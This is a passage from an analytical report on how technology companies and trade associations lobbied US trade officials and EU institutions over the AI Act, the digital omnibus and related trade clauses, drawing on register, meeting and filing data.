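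The trade framework that the United States and the EU announced on 21 August 2025 gave industry groups less on AI than they had asked for. The EU committed not to adopt network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic, and both sides pledged to address unjustified digital trade barriers. In November, CCIA reviewed progress and set out demands on platform regulation, telecoms charges, digital taxes, satellites and cloud procurement. It did not ask for changes to the AI Act, and it mentioned AI mainly in asking the EU not to extend its competition rules for the largest platforms to AI.

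CCIA had signed the July letter only four months earlier, and its silence on the AI Act does not necessarily mean it had changed its mind about the Act. It may have judged that the August text better supported complaints about fees and taxes. It may also have expected the EU to loosen the Act without American pressure, since the July letter already mentions the EU's plans to simplify its rules.

USTR published its next National Trade Estimate on 31 March 2026. CCIA welcomed it, and its summary of the digital barriers USTR identified covered taxes, platform regulation, data storage rules, cloud restrictions, content quotas and payments for news, but not AI rules. The omission suggests that the AI Act was not among the entries CCIA most wanted to highlight, but it doesn't prove that USTR had dropped the Act.

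In July 2026, the digital omnibus postponed the law's duties on high-risk systems. That met part of the Consumer Technology Association's complaint, which was largely about those duties. But the omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's powers over mostly American companies, which legislators would have been unlikely to do if they were giving in to Washington. The omnibus fits better with pressure from European manufacturers, or with the practical delays that its recitals cite, though American pressure may have made the postponement easier to defend.

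The complaint about the AI Act reached the official list and the margins of a negotiation, but no document connects it to a change in the law. Complaints about Canada's digital tax did lead Canada to drop it. That tax fell mostly on foreign companies, so Canada gave up revenue but took no protection away from anyone. The AI Act also binds European companies, and its European supporters would see repeal as a loss. The nine associations quoted EU officials as calling the EU's digital rules "untouchable".

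The next step would be a Section 301 case about the EU's digital rules, and ITIF appears to favour such a case in its filing. The tariffs USTR proposed for the EU in November 2026 concern manufacturing capacity, but once they are in force, American negotiators could offer to lower them in return for changes to other laws, including the AI Act.

Korea may provide another test. On 2 November 2026 CCIA published its *Letter to USTR on Pending Korean Legislation*, whose file name describes the bills as targeting US firms. The Consumer Technology Association's Korean entries a year earlier all concerned competition law and platforms, so AI may not be the main grievance in Korea.

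### The case against listing public-interest laws

Public Citizen uses the same procedure to argue that USTR should list fewer laws. It told the agency to limit the National Trade Estimate to measures such as tariffs, quotas and import licences, and to leave out privacy, competition, online safety and AI laws, especially those that treat domestic and foreign companies alike. It named the AI Act among the entries to remove.

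The two sides disagree about what counts as discrimination. Public Citizen considers a law that applies equally to everyone a legitimate choice by a foreign public. The associations look at which companies bear the cost, and CCIA notes that six of the seven companies under the EU's Digital Markets Act are American. Their argument is strongest when a legislature wrote a law to cover particular foreign firms. It is weaker for AI safety, because the danger that concerns regulators rises with a model's capabilities, and American companies happen to build many of the most capable models. Any rule aimed at those models would count as discrimination if the only test were who bears the cost.

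Public Citizen also worries that if the US government calls a foreign law an illegitimate barrier, companies can use the same label against a similar American law. This could happen with AI audits. The Consumer Technology Association complained to USTR about "expansive audit rights" in Ecuador's draft, and less than a year later Illinois enacted a yearly audit requirement for large frontier developers. The two measures differ in detail, but an industry lobbyist in Illinois could fairly ask why the state was adopting a kind of rule that US exporters had reported as a trade barrier.

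The group's third argument is that bullying other countries over their digital laws will push them away from American suppliers. European leaders have talked about reducing their dependence on American technology, and CCIA itself complains about a Franco-German summit on the subject in November 2025. It is much harder to show that American trade pressure caused this, because Europeans had other reasons to worry about depending on American companies.

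Public Citizen also supports some US pressure on foreign governments. In the same filing, it asks USTR to pay more attention to weak labour and environmental protection abroad, and criticises a Kenyan law that it says would shield American technology companies from Kenyan courts. It wants Washington to push for higher standards in other countries, while the business associations want Washington to keep many of those standards low.

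Changes in the National Trade Estimate suggest that which administration is in office matters more than the number of filings. In the 2024 edition, the Biden administration recognised other countries' "sovereign right" to regulate for legitimate public purposes and left out several digital laws that earlier editions had listed, including the EU's privacy law. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, called the omission disappointing. The Trump administration brought such entries back in 2025 and included the AI Act. Business groups were unhappy with digital regulation under both administrations.

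### Source code and model weights in the North American trade pact

A trade agreement can remove a foreign law or stop governments from passing one in the first place. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars governments from requiring companies to share source code (a program's human-readable instructions) outside an open investigation, according to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Schakowsky (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky sent the letter to USTR on 22 July 2026, during a scheduled review of the agreement.

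Warren and Schakowsky wrote that technology lobbyists want to extend the existing source code protection to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Governments could then not ask for information about how the weights work. Warren and Schakowsky asked the US Trade Representative to reject the extension and delete the existing protection as well.

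They worry that inspectors who have to wait for an investigation may be unable to screen a model before it causes harm. If the USMCA barred governments from asking about weights, Canada might not be able to copy the European Commission's power to evaluate models without breaking the agreement. The clause would also bind the United States, so it could limit what Congress or a state legislature might require. Whether it would cover Illinois's independent audits would depend on the wording.

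For lobbyists, securing a trade clause is more efficient than persuading one parliament at a time, because the clause settles the question for several countries at once. Undoing it means renegotiating the agreement or leaving it.

Companies have a serious reason to keep source code and weights secret. These are among a developer's most valuable assets, and anyone who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training. CCIA says China forces American cloud companies to hand over intellectual property and know-how in order to sell there. A ban on such demands makes sense in an agreement with a government that might pass secrets to local competitors. It is harder to justify between the United States, Canada and Mexico, unless the companies mainly want a template for later agreements with other countries. Warren and Schakowsky argue that the current clause is far broader than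 protection against theft requires. A narrower clause could let safety regulators inspect a model under a duty of confidentiality, although a regulator that held the weights would also become a target for thieves.

The letter is weaker evidence of what the companies asked for, because its account of the proposed extension comes from Public Citizen, which opposes the extension, and it names no company that made the request. The associations' own submissions to the review would be better evidence. Warren and Schakowsky also asked USTR which executives and lobbyists had discussed source code secrecy with officials, and when. A public filing would not answer that, because it contains only what a group was willing to put in writing, not what its representatives said in meetings. The argument over the clause is likely to continue, since USTR asked in October for comments on another joint review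 of the agreement in 2027.

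## Lobbying registers, meeting records and leaked documents

Warren and Schakowsky had to ask USTR which lobbyists its officials had met, but some other contacts between lobbyists and officials are public. The EU runs a register of lobbyists and publishes records of many of their meetings, and US law requires lobbyists to report their clients and spending every quarter. Campaign groups, journalists and academics have added to these records with leaked emails, interviews and comparisons of draft laws with lobbyists' papers.

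A register entry is better evidence of a company's conduct than a consultation reply is, because lobbying costs money. But it shows only how much effort the company made, so two companies that spend the same sum on opposite sides of a law will have similar entries.

### What lobbyists have to disclose

More than 17,500 organisations appear in the EU Transparency Register, which covers lobbying of the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council of member governments. Each organisation gives its location, its number of lobbyists and its fields of interest, chosen from a fixed list. Companies and trade associations also declare a yearly lobbying budget within a band, such as €100,000 to €199,999. They don't divide the budget by law or topic, and they don't say what they are for or against. A company that lists the digital economy as an interest may therefore spend its whole lobbying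 budget on issues other than AI, such as cookie rules.

The location entry can mislead anyone studying influence across borders. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* points out that Google is listed in Ireland and the Chinese carmaker BYD in the Netherlands. A researcher who sorted lobbyists by declared country would count both as European.

Lobbying spending is also hard to compare between companies and their critics. Since September 2021, organisations that call themselves non-commercial have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). So nobody can compare Meta's lobbying budget with a consumer group's.

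The register is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to join because Commission officials may meet only registered lobbyists. There are no fines, so accuracy depends on the companies and a small team of checkers. The European Biogas Association, for example, declared a lobbying budget below €100,000 but €156,000 in payments to outside lobbyists in the same entry.

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a partner group that also campaigns against corporate lobbying, think under-reporting is a significant problem. Their 2025 complaint about suspect entries led to corrections totalling €47.7 million, but additions accounted for only €2.45 million of that. The rest came from companies lowering their figures or from entries that disappeared, so the errors were mostly over-reporting. The complaint covered every sector, so these figures are weak evidence about the tech industry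 in particular.

American lobbyists file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. They report a total sum, the names of the lobbyists, the government bodies they contacted and a broad issue from a set list, such as taxes or trade. The list has no entry for AI, so anyone lobbying on it has to mention it in a free-text box. Lobbyists don't have to split the sum by issue or state their position. The reports cover only the federal government, so a campaign in Brussels or the Illinois legislature may not appear in them.

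### Money and meetings in Brussels

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have added up the tech industry's declared budgets in the EU register every two years since 2021. The total rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, an increase of 55.6% in four years, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a fifth over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 30%.

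"Tech industry" is a broad label. Corporate Europe Observatory's 2023 edition, *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, counted 651 companies and business associations. In 2025 ten organisations accounted for €49 million, about a third of the €151 million total. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) lists them as Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Qualcomm, Google, DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung. Telefónica, a telecoms operator, would receive the network fees that American trade associations asked Washington to stop. The total therefore includes money from both sides of at least one dispute over EU digital law.

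The spending figures also don't separate out AI. Kroet reports that Amazon raised its budget by €4.2 million in two years, but Amazon also has interests in cloud, online shopping and competition law. The total is good evidence that the industry cares more about EU law than it used to, but it doesn't show how much of that concern is about testing or reporting on AI models, or about whether other countries copy the AI Act.

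Meeting records add names, dates and sometimes a subject. The Financial Times combined the register with the meeting lists of the Commission and the Parliament and counted meetings since the European election of June 2024. Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Lobbyismus* reports these results:

| Organisation | Meetings since June 2024 |
|---|---|
| WWF, an environmental group | 431 |
| Transport & Environment, a campaign group | 410 |
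| American chambers of commerce | 396 |
| Government of China | 359 |
| Google and subsidiaries | 302 |
| Apple | 257 |
| Government of Israel | 249 |
| Amazon | 239 |

Only three European companies, TotalEnergies, Volkswagen and Airbus, were in the top 20. About 63% of the meetings with registered organisations were with companies or business associations, and about 23% were with NGOs and think tanks. Google told the Financial Times that its contacts reflected the range of new rules it faces, and Apple and Amazon said they talk to politicians about matters that affect their customers and business.

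The Financial Times calls its figures estimates. It found errors and gaps in the records and checked material by hand, according to the Swedish business site Realtid. Members of the European Parliament also held about 29,000 meetings with organisations outside the register. They must publish their meetings, but the Parliament only recommends that they limit them to registered lobbyists.

Transparency International EU counts 27,523 lobby meetings since the current Commission took office in December 2024, more than in the previous Commission's five years. At the start of 2025, the Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to many more of its managers, which may explain much of the increase.

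An organisation can have many meetings without getting its way. The environmental groups had more meetings than any company but failed to stop the EU weakening parts of its green agenda. According to Dagens PS, another Swedish business site, these groups mostly met Green and left-wing members, who are a minority in the Parliament, while the American companies met members from across the spectrum. Lobbyists also seek out people who already agree with them, so even a large number of meetings may change few votes.

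For AI, the most useful entries are those that name a law. Google held 22 of its 302 meetings on the digital omnibus, the package that loosened parts of the AI Act and was also meant to loosen data protection law. But the count doesn't show whether Google discussed high-risk AI, the AI Office's powers or personal data in training sets. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, mentions a separate count of Commission meetings in which OpenAI and Anthropic are among the American companies with the most, even though they have a much shorter history in Brussels than Google.

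American politics may have encouraged some of this lobbying. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* found that leading American tech firms averaged 37.1 meetings a month with members of the European Parliament at the end of the Biden administration, and 44.5 after President Trump returned. But the Parliament was elected in June 2024, and its members had more laws to discuss in 2025 than in their first months, so some increase was likely whoever was president.

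These records cover one kind of cross-border lobbying, in which a company tries to change a foreign law that applies to it. Google, an American company, does this when it lobbies the EU about the AI Act, which has extraterritorial scope. The records can't show efforts to spread the Act to other countries or to keep it from spreading. A company that wanted to stop Brazil from copying the Act would lobby in Brasília, and the EU register doesn't record lobbying there.

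### Lobbying and campaign money in Washington

Public Citizen, the consumer group that asked USTR to drop the AI Act from its list of trade barriers, has also counted AI lobbyists. In its report *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying reports from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms. They found that 1,332 people lobbied on these topics in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

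Many lobbyists work for several clients. Counting each lobbyist-client pair separately gives 6,110 for 2025. Companies or business groups were the clients in 82% of these pairs, and unions, universities and campaign organisations in the other 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55, Intuit with 51 and Amazon with 48.

The high ranking of Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, shows the limits of the method. A lobbyist counts if a report mentions AI once in a year, even if the rest of the work was about tax returns. Tanglis and O'Grady note that these lobbyists work on many issues. They also warn that the method can miss lobbyists, since one who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been working on data centres.

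The choice of search terms also affects the measured trend. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of clients lobbying on AI almost doubled, from 304 in 2022 to 594 in 2023. An analysis by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, found that it tripled, according to Truthout's *AI is now a major area of focus*. The wider list of search terms probably explains much of the difference, because companies were already lobbying on autonomous vehicles before ChatGPT. In both counts, 2023 was the turning point.

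Dollar estimates have the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* puts lobbying firms' income from AI-related issues at almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025. But a client that pays a firm to work on AI, tariffs and immigration reports one fee, so any figure for AI alone involves a judgement about how much of that fee to count. The $92 million also leaves out what companies spend on their own lobbying staff.

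OpenAI reported spending $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reported $3.53 million. These totals don't show which company is more opposed to regulation. Of the two, Anthropic was the one that asked the government, in the Action Plan consultation, to require tests for national security risks. Both companies also lobby on government contracts, electricity and chips, and Anthropic could have spent its extra $1.3 million on any of these.

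Campaign money is easier to match with a side. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, drew early support from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted a national framework to replace differing state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones. Both groups prepared for the November 2026 midterm elections, where their spending could affect how far state rules such as Illinois's would reach within the United States. Public First Action also favoured export controls on AI chips, but the groups' main dispute was not over whether American rules should spread abroad or European ones should apply to American companies.

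Federal lobbying reports could reveal more about lobbying on foreign rules than these counts suggest. A company that asks Congress or USTR to resist the AI Act can name the Act in the report's free-text box, where a search for foreign laws would find it. Tanglis and O'Grady searched by topic instead, so their 3,570 lobbyists include both people working on the AI Act and people working on power lines, with no way to tell them apart. Even a search by name would miss companies that wrote only "digital trade", and it wouldn't show how much companies spent lobbying on the Act.

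### Setting the omnibus beside companies' demands

Registers leave out whether a group lobbied for or against a measure, so researchers try to work this out by comparing texts. They take a change in a draft law, look for lobbying papers in which groups requested it before the draft appeared, and judge how closely the texts match. This method needs dated papers, which come from consultations, national registers and requests for official documents.

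In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl applied the method to the digital omnibus, as the Commission had proposed it in November 2025. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes requests from companies and associations beside eight proposed changes. Five concern data protection and online tracking. The other three would have amended the AI Act by delaying the duties on high-risk systems, removing a registration duty and letting more companies use sensitive personal data to correct bias. None of the eight would have changed which foreign companies the Act covers.

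The study still matters for cross-border regulation. If Canada or Brazil copies the AI Act, it will probably copy the current version, so a company that weakens the EU text also weakens the rules that other countries may adopt. The study cites a *Politico* article that called the omnibus the end of the Brussels effect.

A peculiar phrase that appears in both a lobbying paper and a law is stronger evidence of influence than a popular demand, because the match is less likely to occur without influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher begins by thinking it equally likely that lobbying did or did not cause a clause, and that a matching request would turn up nine times in ten if it did. If legislators had been going to delay the law anyway, companies would probably still have asked for a delay, say eight times in ten. Finding the request then raises the chance of influence only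 from 50% to 53%. If the clause were so odd that a match would occur by coincidence just once in ten times, finding one would raise the chance to 90%.

Delaying the AI Act was a popular demand. CCIA and DigitalEurope both wanted its duties to wait until at least 12 months after the relevant standards came out, and Meta wanted a pause on implementing and enforcing the Act. European standards bodies were late, so everyone with a product to certify had the same reason to ask for a delay. The Commission's proposal also linked the start to the standards, whether or not the Commission borrowed the idea from industry, and set final deadlines in case the standards never came. The law that passed in July 2026 kept those deadlines as fixed dates but dropped the link, which was the part of the proposal that most resembled the industry's text.

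Meta did not get the general pause it sought. CCIA had asked for the delay to cover guidance and codes of practice as well as standards, which would also have delayed duties on general-purpose models, but the omnibus left those duties in force.

The closest match among the AI changes concerns registration. The Act lets a provider decide that its system isn't high-risk despite being used in a listed high-risk area, but the provider must then enter the system in a public database. Dot Europe, an association of online companies, asked for an end to that duty, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that creates it. DigitalEurope had gone further and asked the EU to abolish both the registration of AI systems and the databases. Dot Europe's request is precise enough to be suspicious, though any opponent of the duty would also suggest deleting the paragraph.

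Some of the study's other matches are looser than its title implies. Google asked the German government for a rule that would let companies refuse requests for personal data that took "disproportionate effort" to answer. The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. Both would have helped a company that gets many requests, but the tests are different. The study also reports that the German government lobbied for this change, and that insurers seem to have been decisive in another, the loosening of limits on automated decisions.

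Another match may come from the Commission's own files. Google wanted websites to be able to measure their audience without asking visitors for consent, and the omnibus proposed an exemption for that. But the Commission had already put a similar exemption into a draft privacy regulation in 2017. Google could have influenced that draft too. We can't tell from the omnibus match alone whether Google persuaded officials or they returned to an old idea.

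The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) counts seven of the eight changes as close to the positions of big technology companies. That would be stronger evidence if the study had also counted the demands that the Commission ignored, which it missed by working backwards from the text. A fairer test would list every request that companies, consumer groups and unions made before the draft appeared, and compare their success rates.

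Some of the companies' requests clearly failed. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) welcomes the proposal as an answer to problems industry had raised for years, but calls it "largely an administrative clean-up" that leaves the most important rules mostly intact. LobbyControl quotes a Meta paper that says the omnibus "falls significantly short". Neither complaint is conclusive, because lobbyists who have won something still have good reason to sound disappointed and ask for more.

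Evidence about access makes the campaigners' explanation more plausible. LobbyControl reports that the Commission held five workshops while preparing the omnibus, where 114 of the 138 participants came from companies and nine from civil society organisations. Officials who hear mostly from companies may adopt their views without copying any paper. Another cause was Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested. It singled out data protection law and the AI Act in September 2024, so companies and officials were drawing on the same prominent argument.

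The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited replies to the study. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not reply, according to the Centre's *EU* page on the dispute. DigitalEurope (2026) replied that big technology firms are a small part of its membership. It says it has 120 corporate members and 43 national associations from industries including machinery, health care and energy, and gives each member one vote. It also says its work on the omnibus was mainly about making the rules workable for those industries.

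In its reply, DigitalEurope disputes whom it speaks for, but not that it asked for the changes. If it is right, European manufacturers had more to do with the delay than Silicon Valley did, as the contents of the omnibus also suggest. But members with one vote each may not have equal influence, because a large company can pay staff to draft the paper that everyone else votes on.

### Interviews, press reports and leaks

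People who work on AI policy can describe influence that lobbying registers don't record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen described direct advocacy, which lobbying reports cover. Ten described the capture of academics, for example through funding, and nine described companies managing the information that officials receive.

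The experts worried about weak rules and no rules, but also about rules that overemphasized some aims at the expense of others. A company can therefore capture a policy by supporting regulation, as the bootlegger does, and a register that recorded only opposition would miss this. The interviews predate the second Trump administration and the enforcement of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so they record how specialists saw the field in its early years. They show what 17 people believed, and specialists who follow the same news can share a mistaken belief.

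Birhane and colleagues (2026) used press reports instead, coding 100 news articles and identifying 249 instances of capture. That is about two and a half per article, so journalists who cover AI policy seem to describe industry influence often. The count can't show how common capture is in AI policy as a whole, because reporters write about meetings that look improper and skip routine ones where an official said no, and several articles may report the same event. Whoever codes the articles also has to decide when ordinary advocacy becomes capture, which companies and their critics dispute.

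Think tank funding has the same ambiguity. *Innovation or irrelevance*, a study by the Dutch research group SOMO of lobbying over EU platform laws, draws on interviews and prints replies from organisations that receive money from technology companies. One of them is ITIF, whose filing on trade barriers favoured an American case against the EU. SOMO accepts that funded organisations may believe their own analysis, but argues that companies choose to fund people whose analysis already suits them. If so, money can change which arguments officials hear most often without anyone lying or taking instructions.

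Leaked documents come closer to showing intentions than these other sources do, because their writers did not expect the public to read them. In October 2020 the French magazine *Le Point* published parts of an internal Google plan against the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms that the Commission was then drafting. The plan included getting American officials to push back against the law and putting more pressure on Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to Breton.

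*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) published an email from March 2026 in which Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries told a Danish official he had heard the Council was about to withdraw some of the Commission's omnibus proposals, and asked for a conversation. In October the member states, with the German government's support, agreed a position that restored many of the proposals. The email shows who lobbied, when and over what concern, which is more than any register does, but the Council agreed its position seven months later, under a different presidency. The email also concerned data protection, since the AI part of the omnibus was already on a separate, faster track.

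Google's 2020 plan was also about platform law and doesn't show what the company wants for AI, but the idea of using American pressure has come up again since. LobbyControl reports that Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that Meta would turn to President Trump if it felt that European rules discriminated against it. A few weeks later, CCIA and its allies used their letter to the president about foreign AI laws to ask openly for the kind of American pressure that Google had planned in private.

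## How positions differ between industries

DigitalEurope defended its work on the omnibus by pointing out that companies in machinery, health care and energy also wanted the law changed. Those industries have their own associations, whose position papers can be compared. In the Commission's 2020 consultation, before there was a law to react to, technology firms and other businesses had favoured similarly strict rules. By 2025 companies faced deadlines, fines and unfinished technical standards.

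### The same questions for every paper

Associations write position papers for particular occasions, so two papers can differ in tone and length even when their positions are the same. A researcher can compare them by checking each for answers to the same questions: whether the rule should bind foreign suppliers, whether other states should adopt it, whether compliance with a foreign or international rule should count at home, and who should write the technical standard. The date of each paper also matters, because associations change their requests as a bill moves. If a paper doesn't address a question, the researcher should record that and not guess, since silence can mean opposition, indifference or disagreement among members.

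Six documents cover a large part of European industry. DigitalEurope's *Digital simplification package* (2025) sets out the demands of the digital sector, including software and cloud companies. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, published an open letter signed by manufacturers, banks and start-ups. Orgalim's *Data & AI Omnibuses* (2026) is a short statement on behalf of technology manufacturers. The federation of German industry, BDI (2026), and the machinery makers' association, VDMA, commented on the omnibus during the negotiations. MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) covers medical technology.

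| Paper | Main request | Bind foreign suppliers? | Should other states adopt the Act? | Should foreign compliance count? | Who writes the standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, June 2025 | Later and fewer duties | No request | Calls the Act a global standard; no request | No request | European standards bodies, not the Commission |
| EU AI Champions Initiative, July 2025 | Two-year pause | No request | No request | No request | No view |
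| Orgalim, January 2026 | More simplification | No request | No request | No request | No view |
| BDI, February 2026 | 24-month delay, fewer duties | No request | No request | No request | No view; wants more time to adopt them |
| MedTech Europe, March 2026 | Delay; duties applied through device law | No request | No request | Partly: existing device frameworks, which use ISO standards | European standards bodies, in line with device standards |
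| VDMA, 2026 | Machinery moved into its own law | No request | No request | No request | No view |

None of the six groups asked the EU to enforce the Act more strictly against foreign suppliers or to persuade other countries to adopt it. DigitalEurope came closest when it wrote of strengthening the Act's "global success", but its proposals for doing so were mostly delays and cuts. The omnibus did not change the Act's extraterritorial scope, so the groups had little reason to discuss it. A manufacturer worried about imports that escaped the Act could still have raised the problem.

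A German company that faces cheaper local rivals in Brazil could ask Brazil to copy the EU AI Act or ask the EU to make the Act cheaper to comply with. European industry asked for lower compliance costs, much as American exporters spent a decade trying to weaken the US foreign bribery law before they backed a treaty. Nobody asked other countries to copy the Act, perhaps because Article 2 already binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU.

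DigitalEurope and BDI wanted the Act weakened for everyone, including foreign suppliers. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. BDI wanted to delete this requirement, and DigitalEurope wanted companies to rely on the assessments that data protection law already requires. Both also wanted to prevent sector laws from being stricter than the Act, which fits the prediction that large companies prefer a common rule that replaces stricter ones.

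DigitalEurope also wanted to end regulators' access to source code. It defines source code to exclude model weights, so its request was narrower than the one Warren and Schakowsky opposed in the North American trade pact.

The papers are evidence against the prediction that companies using AI would push duties onto the developers of general-purpose models. BDI wanted looser thresholds for models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and the companies behind the open letter wanted to delay the duties on all general-purpose models. Manufacturers buy these models, and they may have feared higher prices or late releases more than untested products. They may also have traded support with the developers in their coalition.

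### The campaign for delay

The chief executives of 44 companies called for a two-year pause on the AI Act in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025). The initiative's website lists 58 signatories, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, Philips, the French AI developer Mistral, and start-up associations from Germany and the Netherlands. They wanted the pause to cover both the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models that were due to take effect a month later.

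The two-year delay that Mistral requested would also have applied to American developers. It could still have benefited Mistral, because fixed compliance costs are a heavier burden for a smaller developer. But the request would have been odd if Mistral had hoped to use EU law against foreign competitors.

The letter brought large and small companies together by asking for relief that would benefit start-ups and "large established companies alike". BDI similarly welcomed simpler paperwork for smaller companies and asked for simpler paperwork for all high-risk systems. An investor with stakes in many young companies gains from either kind of relief. In its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), the European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and small firms, also complained about the timetable, arguing that the standards were unlikely to be ready.

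The positions of banks and insurers are less clear. BNP Paribas and Axa signed the letter, but it doesn't mention credit scoring or insurance, so their signatures show only that they wanted more time. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the fund managers' association EFAMA welcomed the amendments as targeted and approved of keeping the Act's core objectives. The most specific request about insurance came from BDI, which wanted official guidelines to state that risk assessments in life and health insurance are generally not high-risk if they affect neither prices nor the choice of customers.

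The Commission rejected the pause at first, according to ActuIA's *Stop the Clock*, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule. The omnibus later delayed the high-risk duties, but by less than the 24 months the companies wanted.

Industry groups also disagreed about how to set the new dates. DigitalEurope's 2025 paper had tied each duty to the publication of its standard, but by February 2026 FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, opposed any such link. FEDIL argued in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that a framework dependent on uncertain standards could not give companies stability. BDI also wanted a fixed date. The organisations quoted in *Simplification Project AI Act Workshop Report* (2026), published by the data policy think tank CIPL, said they needed fixed dates to plan budgets and technical work. MedTech Europe still wanted the start to depend on readiness.

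The law's fixed dates went against DigitalEurope's 2025 paper, but they were not a defeat for industry as a whole, because BDI and FEDIL had asked for them. DigitalEurope's priorities had also changed. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), it wanted legislators to pass the delay separately and quickly, then reopen the substance of the Act.

### Cars, machines and medical devices

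The original AI Act applied directly to some products, including machinery and medical devices. For cars and aircraft, the Commission first had to write AI requirements into vehicle and aviation law. The pause that Mercedes-Benz and Airbus requested would therefore have mattered less for the cars and aircraft they sell than for other AI they use, such as recruitment software.

VDMA wanted the same treatment for machinery and said it would rather keep the original text than accept the compromises negotiators were discussing. The machinery makers largely got their way. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the EU's machinery law.

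The change moves the duties into machinery rules rather than abolishing them. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), which examined the omnibus because some EU product law still applies there, notes that new machinery requirements must reflect the Act's key obligations. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* points out that the Commission has until August 2028 to write these requirements, so workers may have to wait for that protection. Manufacturers can use AI standards until then, but standards can't guarantee protection that the law doesn't provide.

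Medical device makers also wanted their AI duties moved into the law for their sector, but did not get this. They already need approval from notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU governments authorise to check products, and feared a second set of checks under the AI Act. DigitalEurope cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for devices planned to seek authorisation under the Act. In *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), the German device makers' association BVMed argued that device law should take precedence. The European Parliament supported moving the duties, but the member states' position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, which is now lobbying on a revision of the device laws instead.

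MedTech Europe also said it did not want the AI duties removed. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, it welcomed the delay but added, "what must not be delayed is the substance." This position may be sincere, and it also makes commercial sense. A company that already pays for outside inspection gains more from avoiding a duplicate inspection than from lax rules, and hospitals may be more willing to buy inspected devices.

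VDMA and MedTech Europe made similar requests during the same negotiation, and only the machinery makers succeeded. Neither association's paper reveals why.

### Why an exporter may prefer an international standard

The AI Act states what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that it complies with the matching requirements of the Act. This presumption has legal force only where EU law applies, but customers and regulators in many countries may give weight to an international standard from ISO and IEC, the two main global standards bodies.

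Under one international standard, a German machine maker that sells to the EU, Japan and the United States could train its staff once, keep one set of records and show all its customers the same certificate. If the EU has its own standard, the company needs a second set of procedures for part of its sales or has to apply the European version to everything. A manufacturer that sells only in Europe doesn't have this problem. World trade rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable, so a law that does this is harder to challenge as a trade barrier.

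The European Commission recently judged an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable for the EU AI Act's duty on quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it develops and monitors its products. The Commission found that the standard had a different aim and took a different view of risk. ISO management standards generally define risk in terms of an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. A company could therefore manage its risks well in the ISO sense and still sell a system that discriminates against job applicants.

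The European bodies wrote their own standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first to support the EU AI Act. It took effect as an approved standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that already hold ISO certificates now have to work out what else they need. The organisations at CIPL's workshop considered 12 months the minimum for such an adjustment.

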